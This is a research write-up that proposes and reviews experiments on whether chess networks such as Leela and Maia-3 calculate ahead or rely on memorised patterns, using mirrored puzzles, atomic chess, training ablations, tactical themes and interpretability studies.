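| Mirror the puzzle from left to right | Accuracy falls if the mirrored arrangement is rare in training | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Pair a winning sacrifice with a similar one that fails | Leela misses rare refutations more often than common ones | Leela finds rare and common refutations equally often |
| Change a rule | Leela has to learn the new combinations one family at a time | Learning the rule's immediate effects also improves longer combinations |
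| Compare the move with the win probability | Right moves often come with low win probabilities | Right moves usually come with high win probabilities |
| Remove one tactic from training | Leela misses that tactic | Leela still finds it |

### The same tactic on the other side of the board

Mirroring the g6 example puts Black's king on a8. White's knight now goes to b6, and the rook moves from e4 to a4 to give mate. Every line has the same length and result, so the puzzle is no harder for a program that searches. But kings spend much more time on the right side of the board than on the left, so the mirrored pattern should be rarer in training. Leela's training data is public, so a researcher can count how often each version occurs.

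Castling is an exception to the symmetry. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which used mirroring to test language models, had to remove castling rights in 349 of 500 pairs because the mirrored king stands on a square from which it can't castle. Leaving out puzzles in which either side can still castle is simpler. Swapping the colours wouldn't be a useful test, because Leela's input always presents the board from the side of the player to move.

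The filter also biases the comparison between puzzles and their mirror images. It keeps puzzles on which Leela's probability for the solution is at least 50%. Some pass partly by chance, so the mirror images of the kept puzzles will have a lower average probability even if familiarity makes no difference. To correct for this, the researcher can also filter a set of mirrored puzzles and then flip them back to their original orientation. If familiarity matters, the probability should drop more when the flip goes from a common arrangement to a rare one than when it goes the other way.

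Even an engine that searches is likely to evaluate equivalent positions somewhat inconsistently. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela with search on 200,000 random positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or reflecting the board can't change the result. On a scale from −1 to 1, Leela's evaluations of the original and transformed positions differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. The network without search would probably be less consistent.

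### Similar positions with opposite answers

The corrupted positions used for patching already form pairs of this kind, but Jenner and colleagues chose them to have little effect on Little Demon 2. To test for stored patterns, a researcher should choose them by how common the refutation is. For example, the bishop could drop back to h6 in one set, and a queen could make the same block along the same diagonal in another. The researcher would count how often each block occurs in the training games, confirm with an engine that each one refutes the sacrifice, and match the sets on the number of legal moves.

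A pair should count as solved only if Leela plays the sacrifice where it wins and avoids it where it fails. A network that always sacrifices would get half of the boards right but none of the pairs. Further sets could follow Jenner's list of steps, starting with the same block on another column and ending with a trapped queen. The results would show roughly where Leela stops generalising.

### Changing the rules

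Co and Konuganti, in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, gave language models positions from atomic chess, in which a capture also blows up adjacent pieces. They chose 200 positions where the best move in standard chess is a blunder in atomic chess. On the same boards, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much winning probability under atomic rules as under standard rules. More reasoning reduced the gap but didn't close it.

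The choice of positions was essential because the difference did not show in an unfiltered set. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* (Co and Konuganti) treats the conflict between the old and new rules as an adjustable measure of difficulty. Where both sets of rules favour the same move, a model can choose it from memorised patterns.

The models' written reasoning often showed correctly that a move fails under the atomic rules, but the models played it anyway. A bad move therefore does not prove that a model failed to calculate.

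Leela can't follow a new rule explained in words, so a researcher would have to finetune it. One option is to finetune it only on atomic chess positions where the first capture decides the game, then test it on positions where the decisive capture comes on the third ply. p.b. suggested finetuning on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because old patterns would still be useful. Fast learning alone would therefore not show whether Leela was calculating, and the third-ply positions, which were left out of its finetuning, would be the more important test.

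### Comparing the move with the win probability

p.b. compared averages, but a researcher can also measure disagreement in each position. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) does this for AlphaZero by comparing the policy head's probabilities, p, with a second set, v, based on the value head:

disagreement = Σ p ln(p/v)

Suppose the policy head gives the knight sacrifice 70% and all other moves together 30%. The disagreement is 0.02 if the value-based probabilities are 60% and 40%, but 1.03 if they are 10% and 90%. The experiments used simple games with known results, such as Connect Four, and forced mates could serve the same purpose in chess.

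To test what Leela computes in a single pass, it is better to use the win probability from the pass that produced the move, as p.b. did. One could instead get v by running the value head on the position after every legal move, but that adds a ply of search from outside.

The two heads can also disagree for reasons unrelated to look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles they studied, the value head gives a higher win probability to the position after the correct move than to the one after Leela's choice. They attribute the wrong choices to a preference for safe moves in the late layers, and changing the activations to counteract that preference recovered 71.7% of the solutions. A wrong move with a high win probability is therefore poor evidence against look-ahead, while a right move with a low win probability is better evidence of a stored pattern, especially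 in a short forced mate.

Any such test needs a baseline from ordinary positions. In theory, an evaluation should hardly change after the best move. Fluri and colleagues checked this on 400,000 game positions, again with search. The evaluation changed by more than 0.05 after Leela's recommended move in 19.5% of cases, but by more than 0.25 in only 0.2%.

### Removing a tactic from the training data

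In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained language models with 25 million parameters on different sets of chess positions. A model trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions solved 71.9% of a set of mates in one, two and three that it had not seen in training. A model trained on 54,681 positions from games between versions of Stockfish solved 2.1%.

Tang attributes the high scores of chess-trained language models largely to pattern matching. The comparison shows that training data matters a lot, but not which kind of data is responsible, because the puzzle model was trained on about 240 times as many positions as the other model. The other model produced legal moves in only 28.3% of the test positions, so it had hardly learned the rules, let alone tactics. Excluding only the exact test positions also leaves many similar puzzles with the same tactics in the training data.

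p.b. proposed a more precise experiment in the exchange with Jenner. A network learns to predict both the best move and whether the position leads to a forced mate. For one tactic, such as the knight sacrifice on g6, the researcher removes the examples from the mate training but keeps them in the move training. If the network looks ahead, it can still predict the plies, judge the final position, and recognise that the sacrifice leads to mate. p.b. expects it to fail. The final positions should stay in the mate training, since even a network that looks ahead has to recognise a checkmate.

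Jenner expects the network to succeed if the tactic is narrow, but is less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. Both predictions use the same network body, so what it learns about the tactic from the move training could also help it predict the mate. Success would therefore be weak evidence of look-ahead, but failure would be fairly strong evidence that the network can't combine what it knows.

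Removing the tactic from both kinds of training avoids this problem. A comparison network should be trained with the same number of positions removed at random, so that the two networks differ only in which positions are missing. The researcher can then remove broader and broader families of tactics and see when the network stops finding them. Using a small network would reduce the compute needed for repeated training, but it should first show the same patching and attention effects as Leela on the filtered puzzles. Otherwise, its failure would provide little evidence about the mechanism that Jenner and colleagues found.

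## Using players' tactical themes to choose positions

A researcher can choose positions by theme instead of filtering by difficulty. In a fork, one piece attacks two enemy pieces at once. A pin holds a piece in place because moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it. In a skewer, the more valuable piece stands in front, and when it moves, the attacker takes the piece behind it. In a discovered attack, one piece moves and opens a line for another. Lichess tags 13% of its puzzles as forks, 6% as pins, 5% as discovered attacks and 2% as skewers.

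### What players count as a tactic

Chess coaches often tell players to look first at checks, captures and threats. These forcing moves leave the opponent few sensible replies, so a person can follow them several plies ahead. Players likewise think of a tactic as a series of moves that make immediate threats until the opponent can't meet them all. A network that scores every legal move in one pass has no obvious need to start with forcing moves, so it may not group positions the way players do.

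Tactical themes are still very useful for finding mechanisms that deal with attacks, open lines and exposed kings. A program can find every fork in millions of games from the placement of the pieces alone. A researcher can then remove one part of the pattern, such as the attack on the king, and keep the rest.

However, the theme names are imprecise. Lichess tags 7% of its puzzles as sacrifices, while Sandmann and colleagues counted 26% among the puzzles that Leela solves, presumably because their material test also picks up small, temporary losses. Lichess's "quiet move" tag excludes moves that threaten a capture, so a knight move that attacks a queen doesn't qualify, even if it is neither a check nor a capture. The tags also apply to whole puzzles. The fork in a puzzle tagged "fork" may come on the third ply, so a researcher who studies the first ply may be looking at a different kind of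 move.

### Do tactical positions call for calculation?

Research in the psychology of chess only partly supports the idea that tactical positions require calculation and other positions require judgement.

The classic evidence comes from de Groot's *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1965). Between 1938 and 1943, he gave players positions from serious games and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move.

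| Measure | Five grandmasters | Five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Deepest line, in plies | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Moves mentioned in total | 35.0 | 30.8 |

Four of the grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won, while none of the five experts did. The grandmasters calculated hardly any deeper than the experts. According to de Groot, they saw much sooner what the position was about, so the lines they calculated were more relevant.

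In 1944, de Groot showed players positions for a few seconds. Max Euwe, a former world champion, had five seconds to look at a position in which White seemed to have a crushing attack. He recalled all 22 pieces and thought of taking a knight with a rook, which was the only winning move. He added that a minute earlier he wouldn't have dared to call the position won. Euwe had found the move before he was sure of the result. p.b. found a similar gap between Leela's moves and its win probabilities.

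Later researchers disputed how far these results extend. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports Holding's objection that de Groot's weaker group was already about 600 rating points above the average player, which may have hidden differences in search. Studies that included weaker players consistently found that stronger players search more, although some grandmasters searched much less than masters. Campitelli and Gobet, in *Adaptive expert decision making*, also found that search depth increased strongly with skill in the very complex positions they used. Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated de Groot's experiment 70 years later. They found that grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players, but their results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

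A position's complexity therefore seems to matter more than whether it is tactical. Russek (2025) measured the benefit of a deep search over a shallow one, which doesn't depend on themes, and found that players think longer where the benefit is larger. A researcher could sort positions by that benefit and then check how well the themes correspond to it.

Choosing positions by tactical theme will often fail to isolate those that require calculation. Some tactics, such as taking an undefended queen, need almost no calculation, while a pawn race may contain no fork, pin or skewer and still need a lot. If each side has a pawn three steps from promotion, the side to move promotes on the fifth ply and the opponent on the sixth, unless the new queen can prevent it. The player has to work that out before pushing the pawn.

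Stored patterns don't match the themes very well either. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed middlegame positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds. On average, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly from memory, the amateur eight and the beginner four. The master had no advantage when the pieces were arranged randomly. Chase and Simon treated pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other as one stored group, or chunk.

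Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour. In a fork, one piece attacks two enemy pieces, but the master's chunks rarely contained both attackers and their targets. The patterns that help a master recognise a position may therefore be quite different from the named tactics. This evidence comes from only one master, and the patterns a player remembers are not necessarily the ones that bring a move to mind.

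Tactical positions were not especially hard to recognise. The same master recalled 81% of the pieces in nine tactical puzzles and 62% in the ordinary middlegames. But some of the middlegame positions were taken mid-exchange, which the master found confusing, so the difference may have little to do with tactics.

The clearest evidence that planning depth grows with skill comes from four-in-a-row, a simpler game than chess. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) fitted a search model to each player's moves on a 4-by-9 board and took the length of the model's principal variation as the planning depth. Players gained about 90 rating points over five sessions. By the model's estimate, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and overlooking fewer features of the board for 46. If chess is similar, someone who fails a tactical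 puzzle may simply have overlooked a piece.

### Knight forks at different skill settings

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (September 2026) used forks to study Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. Maia-3 takes a rating as part of its input, so Litman could raise its playing strength from 700 to 2500 without changing its weights. The version studied has 23 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads in each.

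Litman wrote a program to find forks of the king and queen in Lichess games. The forking move could not be a capture and had to land on a well-defended square. The program collected 500 positions each for forks by pawns, bishops, knights and rooks. Litman then measured where in the network the important computation happens.

1. Remove the output of one attention head and record how much the network's raw score for the fork changes, in either direction.
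2. Repeat this for all 128 heads, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500.
3. At each rating, average the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers where the removals had larger effects.

The result is the causal centre of mass:

centre = sum of (layer number × total effect in that layer) / sum of total effects

Suppose the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3, those in layer 5 have a total effect of 1, and the rest have none. The centre is (2 × 3 + 5 × 1)/4 = 2.75. If the effect in layer 5 grows to 3, the centre moves to 3.5, although the effect in layer 2 hasn't changed.

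Something similar happens in Maia-3. Between the lowest and highest ratings, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by the other pieces. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces. These figures cover only positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating, including 368 of the knight forks. More than half of the shift for knight forks occurred between ratings of 700 and 1100. The contribution of an early head, L2H8, stayed roughly constant, while two later heads, L5H2 and L7H12, became four to eight times as important and together made up 30% of the total effect at 2500.

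The controls are the best part of the study. Litman edited the boards so that the knight's move gave only a check, attacked only the queen, or attacked two other pieces. To remove the check from a fork, Litman moved the enemy king to the nearest safe square. Litman also measured other moves without changing the board, such as the network's top-ranked blunder that leaves a piece open to capture.

| Move in the knight-fork positions | Shift of the centre, in layers |
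|---|---|
| Fork of king and queen | 0.86 |
| Attack on two other pieces | 0.56 |
| Check only | 0.40 |
| Attack on the queen only | 0.34 |
| Favourite blunder | 0.32 |
| Best alternative to the fork | 0.29 |

Every type of move shifts deeper as the rating rises, even quiet moves that attack nothing. Greater confidence can't explain this, because the knight blunders become less than half as likely and still shift by 0.32.

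Litman points out that the fork's shift is larger than those for the check and the queen attack combined (0.74). Subtracting the general shift of 0.29 from each of the three shifts widens the gap, leaving 0.57 for the fork and 0.16 for the other two together. The effects don't have to be additive, and the 0.29 comes from a slightly different set of positions, but the network seems to treat a fork as more than a check plus an attack on the queen.

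Litman also tested 350 Lichess puzzles for each of 13 tags, measuring how much further the solution shifted than the best alternative move in the same position.

| Tag | Extra shift, in layers |
|---|---|
| Smothered mate (a knight mates a king that its own pieces surround) | 0.30 |
| Discovered attack | 0.28 |
| Hanging piece | 0.24 |
| Fork of any kind | 0.20 |
| Mate in one | 0.15 |
| Mate in three | 0.12 |
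| Mate in two | 0.10 |
| Skewer | 0.09 |
| Pin | 0.08 |
| Sacrifice | 0.01 |

The figure for Litman's own knight forks is 0.51, so the general "fork" tag hides most of the effect. The tag covers forks by different pieces against different targets, and probably includes puzzles in which the fork comes later.

Capturing a hanging piece shifts more than a mate in three, although it needs far less calculation, so layers don't correspond to plies either. Litman compares the deeper layers to the greater planning depth that van Opheusden and colleagues found in people, but the order of the themes does little to support that comparison.

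In Litman's table, the result for sacrifices is indistinguishable from zero, although the patching experiments found that sacrifices produce the strongest look-ahead effects in Leela. These findings don't conflict, because the experiments measure different things in different networks. But whether a researcher concludes that sacrifices are of special interest could depend on which result they have seen. Sacrifices all involve a loss of material, but the moves themselves can be very different.

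The study mainly covers one size of Maia-3, though Litman reports similar early results for two others. Every result depends on the fork-finding rules, which Litman revised several times, for example to deal with discovered checks. A study that starts with forks can show how a network handles them, but not whether the network groups positions in some other way.

### Letting the network form the categories

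Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, worked in the opposite direction, from a network's features to chess concepts. They ran a larger version of Leela on about 12.5 million positions from ordinary Lichess games, then trained simpler modules to imitate each part of the network using sparse features, which are internal signals that are mostly inactive. Each module has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any one square. The training used no chess concepts. After training, the researchers looked at where a feature was most active, gave it a meaning in chess terms, and wrote a rule to test that meaning.

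Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of all rule-satisfying squares where the feature is active.

| Proposed meaning | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight stands here | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's pawns can capture a piece here | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The player's queen or rook can give mate here | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A skewer with check will cost the player a queen or rook | 71.5% | 11.6% |
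| The enemy queen threatens mate in one here | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| This square has the same colour as the one under the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |

For every 1,000 squares that satisfy the skewer rule, the skewer feature is active on 116, and it is also active on about 46 squares that don't satisfy the rule. Removing the feature from every skewer position would have little effect on average, even if it mattered a great deal in the few positions where it was active.

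Lin and colleagues think recall is low because the human descriptions are too coarse. The network may have several narrower features for different kinds of skewer, such as one for each piece that can give the check. That is plausible, and the last row shows that recall can be low even for a very simple idea. But low recall doesn't prove that the other skewers have their own features. Leela may not represent them as skewers at all, or the simplified modules may have lost that information.

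A researcher could test this by collecting the squares that satisfy the rule and looking for other features active there. If ten high-precision features together cover 90% of the squares, "skewer" is a reasonable name for the group. If no small group covers them, the network probably doesn't represent the theme as a unit. The feature's 71.5% precision is a separate problem, because more than a quarter of its activity falls outside the rule and finer types of skewer can't explain that.

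This feature also concerns a skewer against the player to move. In a Lichess skewer puzzle, the solver normally carries out the skewer, so even a large collection of these puzzles might rarely activate the feature.

One case study involves the simplest theme, mate in one. White can mate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but Leela gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. Such failures are rare, since the same network solves 99.6% of mates in one. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mate rose to 91.7%. Switching off a feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. They conclude that Leela gives too much weight to keeping its own position protected. This problem cannot be inferred from the tag "mate in one", and the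 usual filter on Leela's confidence would discard the position.

Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind Leela's two most probable moves. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either set. The average was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. It was 1.63% when Leela strongly preferred one move, and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Features also affected other features behind the same move much more than features behind the other move.

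Leela therefore seems to work on different moves largely in parallel. This is a little like a player considering several candidate moves, but nothing here shows that Leela compares where they lead. The policy head scores each move from only two squares, which also encourages this separation. A study that follows only each puzzle's solution would miss this pattern.

### Positions that would fill the gaps

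Puzzles with quiet moves make up about 4% of the Lichess puzzles, but filters that require an obvious reply probably remove most of them. One useful type is a mate in two whose first ply takes away the king's last escape square. The opponent may have 20 legal replies, none of which stops the mate. If the same mating move works after at least 90% of them, the researcher still knows the third ply's target square, and patching it would show whether the look-ahead results depend on forcing the opponent's reply.

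For defence, the most interesting future ply is often the threat that the defence prevents. Lin and colleagues describe a position where the opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7 and Leela moves a knight to guard that square. A late attention feature carries information from h7 to the square where the knight lands. Lichess has about 381,000 puzzles tagged "defensive move", but the few that Hott checked were all about exploiting a blunder. A better set would contain level positions with one move that stops a mate. If the player is not in check, a researcher can find the threat by letting the opponent move twice in a row and seeing whether that gives mate. The researcher would then patch the target square of the threatened mate.

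A player also calculates when rejecting a tempting move. Suppose White's bishop can take a pawn on a7, but Black can then trap the bishop by moving a pawn to b6. The best move is an ordinary one elsewhere, so no theme describes White's decision. A researcher could look for positions where a weaker network gives the capture a probability of at least 50%, Leela gives it less than 10%, and an engine finds one clear refutation. Copying in the activation on b6 from a board where the trap fails should raise the probability Leela gives the capture. Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect at the square of the opponent's reply, but in their puzzles, unlike here, the reply was not a reason to avoid the move.

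Slow plans are harder to study because the order of the moves often doesn't matter. In a position with locked pawns, a knight may need three moves to reach a strong square and have several routes to it. The third ply depends on the route, so an experiment could look for the destination instead. The comparison board could have an enemy pawn placed so that it can drive the knight away from that square. If patching the destination lowers the probability of every good first move, Leela probably uses information about where the knight is going. The small collection of positional puzzles from Lichess games would be a good place to start.

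Some mechanisms may serve several themes. Lichess has separate tags for capturing a defender, luring it away (deflection) and blocking its line (interference), but a network might handle all three by detecting whether anything still guards a particular square. In the mate-in-one position, one feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along a row. Copying its activation onto h7, as if the rook guarded the pawn there, lowered the probability of the mate from 28.75% to 9.32%. This feature could matter in dozens of themes, although none is named after it.

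To test whether the network has a common mechanism for tracking defenders, a researcher could build sets of three positions with the same target and defender. White captures the defender in one, lures it away in another and blocks its line in the third. If the same attention heads matter in all three, the network is probably keeping track of the defender, but if different heads matter, it may treat the three tactics separately, as players' names for them do. The sets should use the same attacking piece throughout, because Litman's results for forks differ considerably between knights and other pieces.
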